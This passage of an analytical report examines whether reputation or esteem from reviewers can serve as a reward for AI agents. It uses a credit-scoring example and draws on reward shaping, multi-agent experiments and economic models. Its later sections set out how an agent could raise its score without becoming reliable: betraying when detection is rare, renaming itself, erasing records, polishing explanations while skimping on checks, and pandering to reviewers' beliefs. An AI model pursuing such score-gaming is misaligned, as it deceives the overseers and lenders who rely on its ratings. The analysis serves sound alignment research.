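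Even when all the conditions hold, an agent may not find the best policy that the theory describes. Bahrpeyma reports experiments with neural networks in which adding a constant to the potential improved learning, although in theory it should make no difference. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, notes that most successful robotics projects have used simpler shaping rewards without the guarantee.

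### Mixing esteem with the task

If esteem supplements the task reward instead of replacing it, the simplest mixture uses a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

reward = (1 − *w*) × task reward + *w* × esteem

Suppose the bank's task reward measures how many applications the agent processes, and the strict policy scores 0.5 and the pleasing policy 0.6 (invented figures). The bank measures esteem as the plain average of the three reviewers' ratings, which is 0.733 for the strict policy and 0.667 for the pleasing one.

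| Weight on esteem | Strict policy | Pleasing policy | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.600 | pleasing |
| 0.5 | 0.617 | 0.633 | pleasing |
| 0.6 | 0.640 | 0.640 | tie |
| 0.7 | 0.663 | 0.647 | strict |
| 1 | 0.733 | 0.667 | strict |

If the bank rewards the level of esteem at every step, the agent learns the strict policy only when the weight on esteem is above 0.6. If the bank rewards the change in esteem instead, with γ at 0.99 and a task that never ends, esteem has only 1% as much influence, and the weight has to exceed 0.993. If the bank adds γS′ − S as the reward, the agent learns the pleasing policy at every weight below 1, because the added reward can't change how the policies rank. At a weight of exactly 1, all policies tie because no task reward is left.

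The threshold also depends on the units. If the bank converts the same ratings to a scale of 1 to 5 stars, the gap between the two policies becomes four times as large, and the strict policy scores higher at any weight above 0.27. Giving esteem a weight of 0.5 therefore tells us little about its influence unless we also know the scales. It is safer to try several weights and measure how the agent behaves, as Meta has done with chatbots.

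A weighted sum also lets the agent trade esteem for task reward at a fixed rate. With a weight of 0.5, it will accept any loss of esteem for a slightly larger gain in the number of applications processed, even if the reviewers consider the loss unacceptable.

### Reviews that arrive late

A lender may review a loan a year after the agent approved it, when the agent is working on someone else's application. Working out which action earned a reward is called the *credit assignment problem*.

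Many algorithms give most of the credit to the actions closest in time to the reward. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) illustrates the weakness of this with an agent that picks up a key, wanders around for hundreds of steps, and then reaches the goal behind a locked door. The algorithm gives the wandering more credit than picking up the key. Suppose a lending agent approves a weak loan, then approves 50 sound ones, and then receives a bad review for the weak loan. If credit shrinks by 10% with each step back from the review, the weak loan gets about 0.5% as much blame as the last sound one.

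A bank can avoid most of this because every loan has a number. It can treat each application as a separate episode, wait for the review, and match it to the right decision. The delay then slows training without misdirecting it. By the time a borrower defaults, though, the agent may have changed so much that the review describes a policy it no longer uses.

Late reviews also complicate fading. Jøsang and Ismail's method fades reviews in the order they arrive, so a default reported after two years enters the score at full weight. If the bank sorted reviews by loan date instead, the report would enter at a reduced weight. With a forgetting factor of 0.9 and only ten newer reviews, it would count for 35% of its full weight, and reviews written on the day of the decision would dominate the score.

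Some reviews don't refer to any single decision. For example, a lender might report that the system has been disappointing this quarter. One solution, which *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) attributes to Knox and Stone, is to estimate how long people usually take to respond and spread the feedback over earlier events accordingly. If half of all complaints concern the latest step, 30% the step before and 20% the one before that, a complaint worth −1 is split into −0.5, −0.3 and −0.2 across those steps. If the lender was complaining about something five steps back, all the blame goes to the wrong decisions. People may also respond too early, for example by criticising a robot just before it hits an obstacle.

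*Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) discusses methods that also consider actions the agent could have taken but didn't. Suppose lenders complain in 30% of the quarters in which the agent skips bank statements and in 10% of the others. Such a method attributes the difference of 20 percentage points to skipping statements, however long afterward the complaints arrive. This estimate is reliable only if the two groups of quarters are otherwise similar. If the agent mostly skipped statements during a recession, the recession may have caused some of the complaints.

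### Predicting the rating

Reinforcement learning can require many more attempts than people have time to review. Designers therefore often train a *reward model* to predict people's ratings, and the agent trains on its predictions. White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had people rate individual attempts, whereas earlier methods had asked them to compare or rank several. *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out the calculation:

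1. The model predicts a reward for each step and adds these up to get a total for the attempt.
2. It rescales the totals so that the lowest in the batch becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Totals of 2, 5 and 8 become 0, 0.5 and 1.
3. It draws boundaries between the rating classes so that each class contains as many attempts as people put there. If people rated one attempt bad, one neutral and one good, each class gets one.
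4. It adjusts the predicted step rewards to make each attempt more likely to fall in the class that people chose for it.

Over many attempts, this also divides each verdict among the steps that led to it, because steps that keep appearing in highly rated attempts get higher rewards. But the division can be arbitrary. If the agent always sends a friendly message when it asks for a bank statement, we can't tell from the ratings whether people liked the message or the request, and the model may reward the message.

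*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) introduces a method that trains the model on the order of the ratings, so that "good" ranks above "neutral" and "neutral" above "bad". In simulated robot tasks, with both human and simulated raters, the method matched or outperformed earlier ones based on ratings or comparisons. This is encouraging for using reviews as a training signal, although raters can judge whether a simulated robot walks much more easily than whether a borrower will repay.

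A reward model that rates each decision separately does not need a standing score. A careless decision gets the same low rating after 98 good ones as after 8, so a long good record no longer softens the penalty for a lapse. This approach also moves further from Chen's idea, because the agent no longer has a reputation to lose. Bahrpeyma distinguishes learned rewards that replace the task reward from true reward shaping, which keeps the task reward. Ng and colleagues' guarantee does not automatically extend to replacements, so the agent can learn to act on any mistake in the reward model.

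### Learning from a trustworthy exemplar

In Chen's second route, which needs no reviews, the designers would observe a trustworthy human credit scorer, work out what reward function would explain her decisions, and use it to train the agent. This is called *inverse reinforcement learning* because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and finds the behaviour.

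In a common version, the designers list features that might matter to her, such as whether she has seen a bank statement, how long the applicant waits and whether her colleagues approve. The program sets a trial weight for each feature, computes the best policy for those weights and compares that policy with her decisions. If she asks for statements more often than the policy prescribes, the program raises the weight on statements and recomputes the policy. It repeats this process until the policy roughly matches her decisions.

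Many reward functions lead to the same behaviour, which the course notes *Inverse RL* describe as an immediate problem. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, since no choice is then worse than another. More realistic reward functions can also be impossible to tell apart. If the officer's colleagues approve every time she asks for a statement, her decisions fit a reward for statements alone, a reward for approval alone, and any mixture of the two.

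If the officer's reward function includes the reward-shaping term γS′ − S, where S is her own reputation, her best policy is the same as it would be without the term, so nobody can tell from her best decisions whether it is there. This ambiguity is harmless for training an agent, because the term wouldn't change the agent's best policy either. The ambiguity between valuing statements and valuing approval is much more serious, because an agent that learns to value approval will stop asking for statements if its new reviewers prefer speed.

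Observing the same person in different situations can help identify her motives. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse and colleagues (2022) explain in general terms which reward functions can't be distinguished using a given source of data, and why combining behaviour from several tasks narrows the possibilities. A bank could compare cases that colleagues will review with cases that nobody will see. If the officer asks for statements in 95% of the first group and 94% of the second, esteem explains little of her care. If the figures are 95% and 60%, esteem might explain a lot, but so might a fear of losing her job or a bonus for good reviews. To separate esteem from these other motives, the bank would need reviewers whose opinion she values but who have no power over her pay or position. It would also need to be sure she believed nobody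 would ever see the unreviewed cases.

A trustworthy exemplar may not have the motive that Chen wants to copy. A trustworthy officer, in Pettit's sense, is careful because she is loyal, virtuous or prudent. She would presumably check the statement even if no one would think better of her for it, so a correctly inferred reward function would give esteem a weight close to zero. The designers could learn an esteem-sensitive reward function only by observing someone who takes more care when other people's opinion of her is at stake, and few banks would choose that person as their model of a trustworthy employee.

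## Experiments with learning agents that reward each other's reputation

Several research groups have trained simulated agents that judge one another. In the version closest to Chen's proposal, an agent's reputation among its neighbours directly affects its reward. The agents play simple games in which each gains by being selfish but all do better if they help one another, so researchers can count how often they help.

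### Social dilemmas and indirect reciprocity

Game theorists call these games *social dilemmas*. In the best known, the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the payoffs in one version, with the row player's payoff first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −0.3, 1.3 |
| **Defect** | 1.3, −0.3 | 0, 0 |

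A player always earns more by defecting, getting 1.3 instead of 1 if the other cooperates and 0 instead of −0.3 if the other defects. But both players earn more if they both cooperate (1 each) than if they both defect (0 each). The game gets harder as the payoff for defecting against a cooperator (T, here 1.3) rises, or as the payoff for cooperating alone (S, here −0.3) falls.

Two related games are milder. In the *snowdrift* game, cooperating alone is better than nobody cooperating. For example, if two drivers are stranded, each would rather clear the road alone than stay stuck. In the *stag hunt*, cooperating is best if the other player also cooperates, but worse than defecting if they don't.

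Strangers who won't meet again can't punish a defector later, but they can use *indirect reciprocity*, which means helping those whom others report as helpful. For example, Ann helps Ben, and Carla hears about it and later helps Ann. If helping lowers the helper's payoff by *c* and raises the recipient's by *b*, then with discount factor γ, Ann gains overall when the discounted value of Carla's help, γ*b*, exceeds *c*. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) finds that this same condition, γ > *c*/*b*, can sustain cooperation under eight strategies when agents can almost always see reputations. If *c* is 1 and *b* is 5, γ must exceed 0.2.

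A *social norm* is the rule that assigns an agent a reputation based on its behaviour. Under *image scoring*, helping makes an agent good and refusing makes it bad, even if it refused to help a bad agent. Under *Stern Judging*, an agent is good if it helps a good agent or refuses a bad one, and bad otherwise. Under *Simple Standing*, an agent is bad only if it refuses to help a good one.

### How LR2 works

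*Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces Learning with Reputation Reward (LR2), a method in which agents learn how to judge their neighbours instead of being given a norm. Each agent has two small neural networks. Its *action policy* chooses whether to cooperate, based on its own reputation and its neighbours'. Its *evaluation policy* rates each neighbour from 0 to 1.

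In the main experiments, 400 agents sit on a grid with four neighbours each, and training repeats these steps:

1. Each agent makes one choice, which applies to all four neighbours, and adds up its payoffs from the four games.
2. Its neighbours rate it. Its reputation, P, is a running average of their ratings, and every neighbour counts equally.
3. The program adjusts the agent's payoff for its reputation and trains the action policy on the result.
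4. The agents play again with their new action policies. The program then trains each evaluation policy to give ratings that lead neighbours to behave in ways that benefit the rater, with a penalty for disagreeing with other agents' ratings of the same neighbour.

The reward in step 3 is

reward = β × payoff + (1 − β) × P × payoff

where β, between 0 and 1, sets how selfish the agent is. At β = 1, reputation has no effect on the reward.

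The formula for step 4 adds up the differences between what the rater earned from each neighbour and the rater's average per neighbour. As printed, the formula always gives zero, so the experiments presumably used the differences in some other way.

LR2 rewards the level of reputation rather than its change, and it multiplies the payoff by reputation instead of adding the two. An agent that earns nothing in the game therefore gets no reward, however high its reputation. Suppose β is 0.5, steady cooperators have a reputation of 0.75 and steady defectors have 0.1, roughly in line with the ratings that trained agents gave. A cooperator then keeps 87.5% of its payoff and a defector keeps 55%. Cooperation earns more than defection against a cooperating neighbour (0.875 versus 0.715), but defection still earns more against a defecting neighbour (0 versus −0.26).

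Reputation has therefore turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. With these figures, an agent does better by cooperating only if at least three of its four neighbours cooperate. The training results fit this. About half the agents cooperated at the start, and cooperation fell while they were still learning to rate one another. Small clusters of cooperators survived and expanded once the agents had learned to give defectors ratings near zero. The agents were slower to give cooperators high ratings.

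### How much cooperation LR2 produced

Ren and colleagues compared LR2 with two simpler versions. In one, agents saw only their neighbours' past moves. In the other, agents also rated one another and saw the reputations, but β was 1, so reputation did not affect their rewards. The table shows how often agents cooperated after training.

| Game | T, S | No reputation | Reputation seen only | LR2 |
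|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, mild | 1.1, −0.1 | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, harder | 1.3, −0.3 | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Snowdrift, mild | 1.1, 0.1 | 50% | 99% | 100% |
| Snowdrift, harder | 1.3, 0.3 | 49% | 98% | 99% |
| Stag hunt, mild | 0.9, −0.1 | 10% | 98% | 100% |
| Stag hunt, harder | 0.7, −0.3 | 28% | 99% | 100% |

The harder prisoner's dilemma best supports Chen's idea, because letting agents see reputations achieved nothing there, while including reputations in the reward produced almost full cooperation. In the other five cases, letting agents see reputations was nearly enough on its own.

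A moderate penalty for disagreement increased cooperation, which was highest when the penalty had a weight of 0.2. In the hardest case tested, with T at 1.37, giving agreement as much weight as the rater's own payoff produced the least cooperation, presumably because raters who copy one another pass on less of what they have each seen.

### Where cooperation broke down

These results depend heavily on β. With T at 1.30 and S at −0.33, agents cooperated 98% of the time at β = 0.5, 82% at 0.6 and only 15% at 0.7. With T at 1.37, the figures were 92%, 15% and 0%. The example above suggests that cooperation falls because, at β = 0.7, defecting against a cooperator again brings a higher reward (0.949) than cooperating (0.925).

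Cooperation also depended on the number of neighbours. In the lattice tests with T at 1.30, it was 97% with three neighbours, 82% with four and 1% with eight. When agents met random partners instead, cooperation stayed at 98% or more with one or four partners per round but collapsed with eight. The reputation formula was the same throughout, so a formula that works in one group may fail in a larger one.

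Even a small share of agents that ignored their reputations greatly reduced cooperation. When Ren and colleagues rewarded 10% of the agents only for game payoffs, cooperation fell from 82% to 35%. With 30%, it fell to zero. This is a familiar weakness of a stag hunt, where cooperating is worthwhile only if enough others do it.

LR2 did not always outperform fixed norms, although the paper describes it as consistently better. At T = 1.37, Simple Standing produced 37% cooperation, compared with 15% for LR2 with β at 0.6. LR2 did much better with β at 0.5. Stern Judging produced no cooperation on the grid, perhaps because an agent that makes one choice for all four neighbours can't help the good ones and refuse the bad ones.

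Two groups developing rival methods have since criticised LR2. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning*, point out that when the payoff is negative, multiplying it by reputation penalises agents with good reputations more. Suppose an agent cooperates, its neighbour defects, and it loses 0.3. With β at 0.5, the agent's reward is −0.3 if its reputation is 1, but only −0.15 if its reputation is 0. Training therefore discourages reputable agents most strongly from cooperating alone, which some agent has to do before cooperation can spread. Adding esteem to the payoff instead would avoid this.

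*The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) placed a single LR2 learner among opponents with fixed rules, and the learner learned to give almost nothing to anyone. Unlike in the original test, these opponents did not learn how to rate. That is closer to the situation of an AI agent whose human reviewers already have their own standards, so the failure is worth taking seriously.

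### Reputation as information

Other researchers do not change the reward and only let agents see one another's reputations. In an early study, *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021), ten agents played a prisoner's dilemma in random pairs. A central observer labelled each agent good or bad using the Stern Judging norm. Helping lowered an agent's own reward by 1 and raised its partner's by 5. Models in which agents copy their more successful peers had predicted at least 70% cooperation, but these agents, which learned only from their own experience, cooperated hardly more than they did under a norm that labelled everyone bad. Even when helping raised the partner's reward by 10, cooperation reached only about 40%.

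The agents failed partly because a good reputation benefits an agent only if others act on it. If everyone ignores reputations, helping lowers an agent's reward by 1 and brings nothing back, so each agent learns to refuse. Agents also behave erratically early in training, so their reputation labels are poor evidence of what they will do next.

The labels had no built-in meaning, so some agents learned to help those labelled "good" and others those labelled "bad". Either rule could have worked if all the agents had followed it. LR2 avoids part of this problem because an agent with a higher reputation keeps more of any positive payoff, whatever the other agents do.

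Anastassacos and colleagues tried two remedies:

- They replaced some learners with fixed agents that helped only those with good reputations. Two such agents in ten were enough to bring the rest to cooperate reliably, because a good reputation now had a guaranteed value.
- They mixed each agent's payoff with the payoff it would get from playing against itself. With equal weights, an agent that always helps earns 1.5 more per game than one that never does, whoever it meets. This raised cooperation to at most 75%, since agents still disagreed about the labels.

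Combining fixed agents with the self-play payoff produced at least 90% cooperation, even when only 5% of agents were fixed. Cooperation was much harder to achieve when the agents also had to learn how to assign the reputation labels. In that case, the learners cooperated only 30% of the time when half the population was fixed, and adding the self-play payoff raised this to 80%.

More recent work is less pessimistic. *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chiva Gil, 2026) describes a doctoral project at the University of Amsterdam that treats reputation as public information which agents may use if it benefits them. In simulations with 500 agents, populations learned to cooperate under the norms Stern Judging and Simple Standing but collapsed into defection under the others. Once enough agents were helping only those with good reputations, the rest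 quickly did the same.

Chiva Gil attributes much of the difference from the earlier failures to the learning algorithm and to what agents can see. For example, cooperation was more likely when the algorithm updated its estimates with some randomness. His simulations still use a central judge and a one-shot game. He plans to study longer games and gossip that may be dishonest, but those results do not seem to have appeared yet.

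Learning the value of a reputation from game payoffs alone is difficult because the reward arrives indirectly. An agent helps another, the recipient reports it, the report changes how a third agent behaves, and only then does the first agent benefit. Lin and colleagues had the learner model how each of the other agents acts and rates, so that it could calculate how a change in its own behaviour would eventually affect its payoff. With no reputation term in its reward, the learner reached 99% of the payoff available under full cooperation, or 79% when no pair met more than once. *Emergence of cooperation* (2026) likewise attributes the benefit of reputation to its effect on how agents learn from one another, rather than to any direct reward for cooperating.

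Song and colleagues also trained their agents on game payoffs alone. They then placed a trained agent among others that used various strategies, including two that always cooperated. The agent cooperated slightly less with those two, since they would help it anyway, but it did not defect against them completely because the other agents would have found out. This is a concern for anyone who relies on reputation, since a credit-scoring agent might similarly learn to take less care with a lender that never complains.

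Reputation can also help explain how people behave. Kevin McKee and colleagues (2021) developed a reinforcement-learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups. Ren and colleagues cite it as an example of norms arising through agents' internal rewards, so it is closer to LR2 than to the work on reputation as information. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) studies a similar subject in a game where players provide a shared good.

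### Agents that pay one another

An agent in LR2 gives up none of its own reward when it gives another agent a good rating. LR2's training of its raters is partly based on an earlier method in which agents can send one another part of their own reward. Chelărescu (2021) found in the master's thesis *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that these transfers let one agent exploit another.

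Chelărescu used a two-player game called Escape Room. One player has to pull a lever, losing 1 point of reward, so that the other can leave through a door and gain 1.1. If both stay where they are, neither gains or loses anything. At first, the agent at the door rewarded the other for pulling the lever. Once the lever-puller's policy had settled, the agent at the door stopped rewarding it, but the lever-puller kept pulling at a loss. He measured exploitation as how much better off an agent would have been learning alone.

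He then let the agents reject payments. This ended the exploitation but also the cooperation, and both agents stayed where they were. In Cleanup, a more complex game, one agent has to clean a river so that apples will grow for the other. Here the payer lost out. The apple collector paid so much that it finished with about −60, while the cleaner finished with about +100. Agents trained without payments earned about 5 each.

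When ratings are free to give, raters can't save money by withholding them, but they may still be tempted to use them selfishly. Whoever controls the ratings can train an agent to serve their own interests at other people's expense. For example, if lender L1 dominates the reviews, it could teach the scoring program to favour L1's customers.

### From simulated neighbours to human reviewers

LR2 shows that a reward based on other agents' opinions can produce cooperation that does not arise when agents merely see those opinions. But its judges have a much easier job than a bank's reviewers. LR2's judges also play the game, so a judge whose ratings encourage defection soon gets lower payoffs, and training corrects the ratings over thousands of rounds. By contrast, a loan officer who gives a high rating to a fast, careless approval may have changed jobs by the time the borrower defaults.

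Indirect reciprocity is also hard to transfer to systems such as credit-scoring programs. Simulated agents protect their reputations because they will need help later, but a credit-scoring program needs nothing from the bank. Its designers would have to create some benefit for a good reputation or include reputation in the reward, as LR2 does.

LR2's formula would not necessarily help them. In the earlier lending example, adding esteem to the task reward favoured the strict policy once esteem had enough weight. Multiplying the two favours the pleasing policy at every value of β, because its 20% lead on the task outweighs the strict policy's 10% lead in esteem. Trained LR2 agents gave cooperators reputations more than seven times as high as defectors', a far wider gap than one would expect from human reviewers, who rate nearly everything as good.

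An LR2 agent also has only two moves, and its neighbours see which one it makes, so it can't look cooperative without cooperating. Ren and colleagues could count the cooperative moves without consulting the ratings, whereas a bank has no such count of its wrongful refusals. If reputations had risen while cooperation fell, the researchers would have noticed.

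## How a score can rise while reliability does not

Unlike the LR2 agents, a credit-scoring agent has several ways to raise its score without becoming more reliable. Economists have studied most of them in people and firms, using models in which everyone acts in their own long-term interest. These models indicate what an agent could learn from a reputation score, even if it never calculates its long-term interest.

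### Building a reputation and spending it

Suppose good standing earns an agent *v* in every period, starting with the next one. With discount factor γ, this is worth γ*v* + γ²*v* + γ³*v* + …, which adds up to *v*γ/(1 − γ). If someone detects a betrayal with probability *q*, and the agent then loses its standing for good, betrayal pays when

one-off gain > *q* × *v* × γ/(1 − γ)

When *v* is 1 and γ is 0.9, the gain from betrayal has to exceed 9 if detection is certain, but only 1.8 if the chance of detection is 20%. The same thresholds apply to an agent that keeps betraying people until someone catches it.

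Suppose a scoring agent can earn an extra reward of 3 this month by approving a batch of weak applicants. If lenders always traced the defaults back to that batch, the agent would do better to stay careful. If they trace them only one time in five, because the defaults arrive two years later among thousands of others, the agent does better to approve the batch. A more far-sighted agent, with γ at 0.99, would still do better to stay careful, because the extra reward would have to exceed 19.8 to make approving the batch the better choice.

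The threat of losing a good reputation does not motivate an agent that has already lost it. Levine (2021) describes an equilibrium in which a player with a bad reputation is dishonest and so keeps the bad reputation. An agent's effort can also depend on the kind of news reviewers receive, according to a model that Wolitzky's (2024) lecture slides, *Reputation in Markets*, attribute to Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn. If customers learn about a firm mainly from occasional successes, the firm works hard while its reputation is low and slackens once it is high. If they learn mainly from failures, a firm with a high reputation works to protect it, but one that has had a failure stops trying. Defaults are failures, so a lending agent that gets most of its reviews after defaults might work to protect a good reputation but make no effort to repair a bad one.

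### Starting again under a new name

Giving a disgraced agent a fresh start would restore its incentive to behave well, but it would also reduce how much an agent loses by betraying someone. Suppose a new agent earns nothing from its standing for *n* periods and the full *v* after that. An agent that can change its name loses only the value of those *n* periods if someone catches it. With γ at 0.9 and *n* at 3, the loss is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, or 2.44, instead of 9. With a 20% chance of detection, any gain above 0.49 makes betrayal worthwhile. If people trust newcomers immediately, the agent loses nothing, so any gain makes betrayal worthwhile.

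Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this problem on the internet, where people can easily create new identities. They found that a lot of cooperation can survive if newcomers accept poor treatment from players with established reputations. This treatment also harms honest newcomers. Raising *n* to 12 in the example would raise the loss from a detected betrayal to 6.5, but every honest new agent would lose 6.5 too. Similarly, a bank that restricted each new scoring program to small loans for a year would have to wait a year for the full benefit of a better program.

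The company that sells a scoring program can rename it, even though the program usually can't rename itself. A new agent scores 0.5 under Jøsang and Ismail's formula, so a company would gain by renaming any program that scores lower.

Deleting single entries from a record is subtler than changing a name. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2023) models a player who is either an honest type who never erases anything or an opportunist who can erase what he has just done at a small loss to himself. With a long enough good record, the opportunist can earn more than he would if everyone knew he was honest. Yet if he lives long enough, his lifetime payoff is close to the worst that others can impose on him. Easy erasure therefore destroys most of the value of a reputation even for the player who can erase, so a company selling scoring programs might have reason to let someone else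 keep the logs.

### Effort that goes into the signal

An agent can also raise its score by working on whatever reviewers use to judge it. Holmstrom (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, a paper he wrote in 1982, modelled this for a manager with no bonus, whose pay depends on how talented employers think he is. Economists call his motive *career concerns*. His output each year is

output = talent + effort + luck

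Employers see only the manager's output, and neither they nor the manager knows how talented he is. Each year they pay him what they expect him to produce, based on his record. Extra effort this year therefore makes him look more talented and raises his pay later.

Suppose employers give their initial belief about a manager the same weight as one year's output. In year 2 they weigh that belief and his year 1 output equally, so an extra unit of output in year 1 raises his pay by 1/2 in year 2, 1/3 in year 3, 1/4 in year 4, and so on. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, these increases are worth 1.56 in total. An extra unit produced in year 10 is worth 0.53 to him, and one produced in year 50 is worth 0.15. Because each unit is worth 1 to the firm, the manager works too hard at first and too little later.

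The employers know how much effort to expect and subtract it when they estimate his talent, so his effort doesn't mislead them. But he has to keep it up, because if he worked less, they would still subtract the expected effort and think him less talented than he is. Holmstrom compares this to a rat race. In his extreme case, schooling has no productive value, but students still work hard for grades.

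Suppose loan officers rate a scoring agent highly when its explanations are clear, because good programs usually explain their decisions well. An agent trained on those ratings will learn to spend more of its computing time on explanations and less on checking documents. Experienced officers may learn to discount polished explanations, but they would then underrate an agent that stopped polishing them. A reputation formula that simply averages ratings doesn't discount polish at all, so the score can rise while the lending decisions get worse.

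In Holmstrom's model, the manager's incentive to work lasts only if talent keeps changing, because employers otherwise become nearly certain how talented the manager is. With changing talent, effort settles at a higher level when talent changes more and a lower one when luck plays a larger part. (Heinsalu's 2018 corrigendum fixed some of the mathematics, but the results stayed qualitatively the same.) If a scoring program's makers updated it every few months, reviewers would have a reason to keep paying attention.

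### The honest mechanic

In the models so far, an agent with better motives would do better work. In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) construct a case in which concern for reputation makes a well-meaning expert useless.

A mechanic serves a series of motorists who each come once. Half of the cars need a tune-up and half need a new engine, and only the mechanic can tell which. A good mechanic wants exactly what the motorist wants, while a bad one replaces every engine. Motorists can see which repairs he has done before, but not whether the cars needed them.

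Suppose that 10% of mechanics are bad, and that the right repair is worth 1 to the motorist and to a good mechanic, the wrong repair is worth −2, and staying away is worth 0. Bad mechanics replace every engine they see. If good mechanics always do the right repair, they replace half, so each replacement doubles the odds that a mechanic is bad.

| Engines replaced in a row | Chance that the mechanic is bad |
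|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 3 | 47% |
| 4 | 64% |
| 5 | 78% |

A motorist expects 1 from a good mechanic and −0.5 from a bad one, so she stays away once the chance that he is bad exceeds 67%. A good mechanic has replaced four engines in a row, and the fifth car also needs a new engine. If he replaces it, he earns 1 and nobody hires him again. If he does a tune-up instead, he earns −2 today but proves that he is good, because a bad mechanic would never do one. If motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be good, his future earnings are then worth 9 when γ is 0.9. The unnecessary tune-up therefore earns him 7 in total, and the honest repair earns him 1. He prefers the tune-up whenever γ is above 0.75.

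The next motorist also knows that after four engine replacements even a good mechanic will do a tune-up whatever her car needs, so she stays away. Since a fourth replacement would now end his business, he faces the same temptation after three. The argument repeats until nobody hires him at all, although 90% of mechanics are good and want to help. Without the assumption that motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be good, he may get some work, but his average payoff still approaches zero as he becomes more patient.

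The lending version works only if lenders can stop using a program and fear that it may be a bad type. Suppose some programs refuse every applicant because their makers have to compensate lenders for defaults. A sound program that has just refused four hopeless applicants might then approve a fifth, only to keep lenders from mistaking it for a program that refuses everyone.

In *When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008), the problem persists even when motorists also learn how earlier repairs turned out, unless that information is perfectly accurate. Showing motorists only recent repairs doesn't help much either. *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory* finds that a long record still produces the collapse, a short one contains too little information to affect motorists' decisions, and no length in between avoids both problems.

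Mechanics who do the right repair regardless of their reputation would solve the problem if there were enough of them. With the figures above, motorists would always hire if they thought more than a third of mechanics were like this. A small number would be enough only if bad mechanics were far rarer still.

Ely and Välimäki also show that everyone involved can avoid such losses when they all have long-run objectives. This should reassure a bank that runs its own scoring program for years, because it can tolerate an unlucky run of refusals in order to learn more. The danger is greater for a public service whose users try it once and leave.

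### When correct advice lowers the adviser's standing

The mechanic's customers didn't see results, but *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) shows that an adviser can lose standing by giving correct advice even when everyone eventually learns the truth. In Morris's opening example, a social scientist who is not racist has concluded that affirmative action is a poor way to address racism. If she said so, a policy maker would be more likely to think she is racist, and he would then discount her advice on other matters. She might recommend affirmative action just to keep her influence.

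His model has an adviser whose information is usually right and a decision maker who doesn't know whether she is biased. To adapt it to lending, suppose a program judges correctly in 75% of cases whether an applicant will repay, and half of all applicants will. Half of all programs are sound. The rest come from companies that earn a commission on each loan, so they always recommend approval. If sound programs report honestly, a lender should revise its opinion of a program as follows:

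| Recommendation and outcome | Chance that the program is sound |
|---|---|
| Before any recommendation | 50% |
| Refuse, whatever the outcome | 100% |
| Approve, applicant would repay | 43% |
| Approve, applicant would default | 20% |

A program's standing drops from 50% to 43% when it correctly recommends approval, because biased programs recommend approval for good applicants even more often than sound ones do. When a sound program has good news about an applicant, its standing will average 37% if it recommends approval and 100% if it recommends refusal.

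Whether a sound program stays honest depends on how much today's loan matters compared with its reputation. The adviser in Morris's model wants a good reputation only so that people will listen to its good advice later. Even so, if later decisions matter enough, the lender learns nothing from either recommendation in the first round. When sound programs recommend refusal to protect their reputations, a refusal conveys less, so they lose less by lying. Biased programs also no longer have a reason to stand out by recommending approval.

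Morris notes that this analysis of the first round holds whatever the adviser's reason for caring about reputation. It should therefore apply to an agent whose designers put esteem into its reward. Giving esteem more weight favoured the strict policy in the earlier lending example, but here it could stop a sound program from reporting good news.

In this model, caring about reputation can also lead biased advisers to tell the truth more often, and it helps the decision maker identify them. Morris finds that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the loss of honest advice. In a later model, from *Good Lies* (2019), some misreporting improves future decisions, but only if biased experts tell most of the lies.

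The result also depends on the bias having a known direction. In this simple version with two possible recommendations, honest reporting could survive if equal numbers of programs favoured approval and refusal. A bank that knows which way bad programs usually lean might therefore want to correct for that bias before converting reviews into reward.

An adviser can also improve its reputation by telling people what they already believe. Wolitzky describes a model by Scharfstein and Stein in which a financial adviser wants to look well informed. Suppose a lender thinks that 90% of applicants with irregular incomes will default. The lender would expect a perfectly informed program to recommend refusing 90% of them, and a program that guessed at random to recommend refusing 50%. If the lender initially sees a 50% chance that the program is well informed, a recommendation to refuse raises that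 estimate to 64%, and a recommendation to approve lowers it to 17%. These figures apply until the outcome is known, and the lender may never learn whether a refused applicant would have defaulted. If the lender's belief is wrong, a program rewarded for looking well informed has little incentive to correct it.

### Easy cases and lenient reviewers

In Holmstrom's second model, a manager chooses which projects to propose. Each project tests his talent, and he prefers projects that would leave him with an excuse if they failed, whereas the firm cares about profit.

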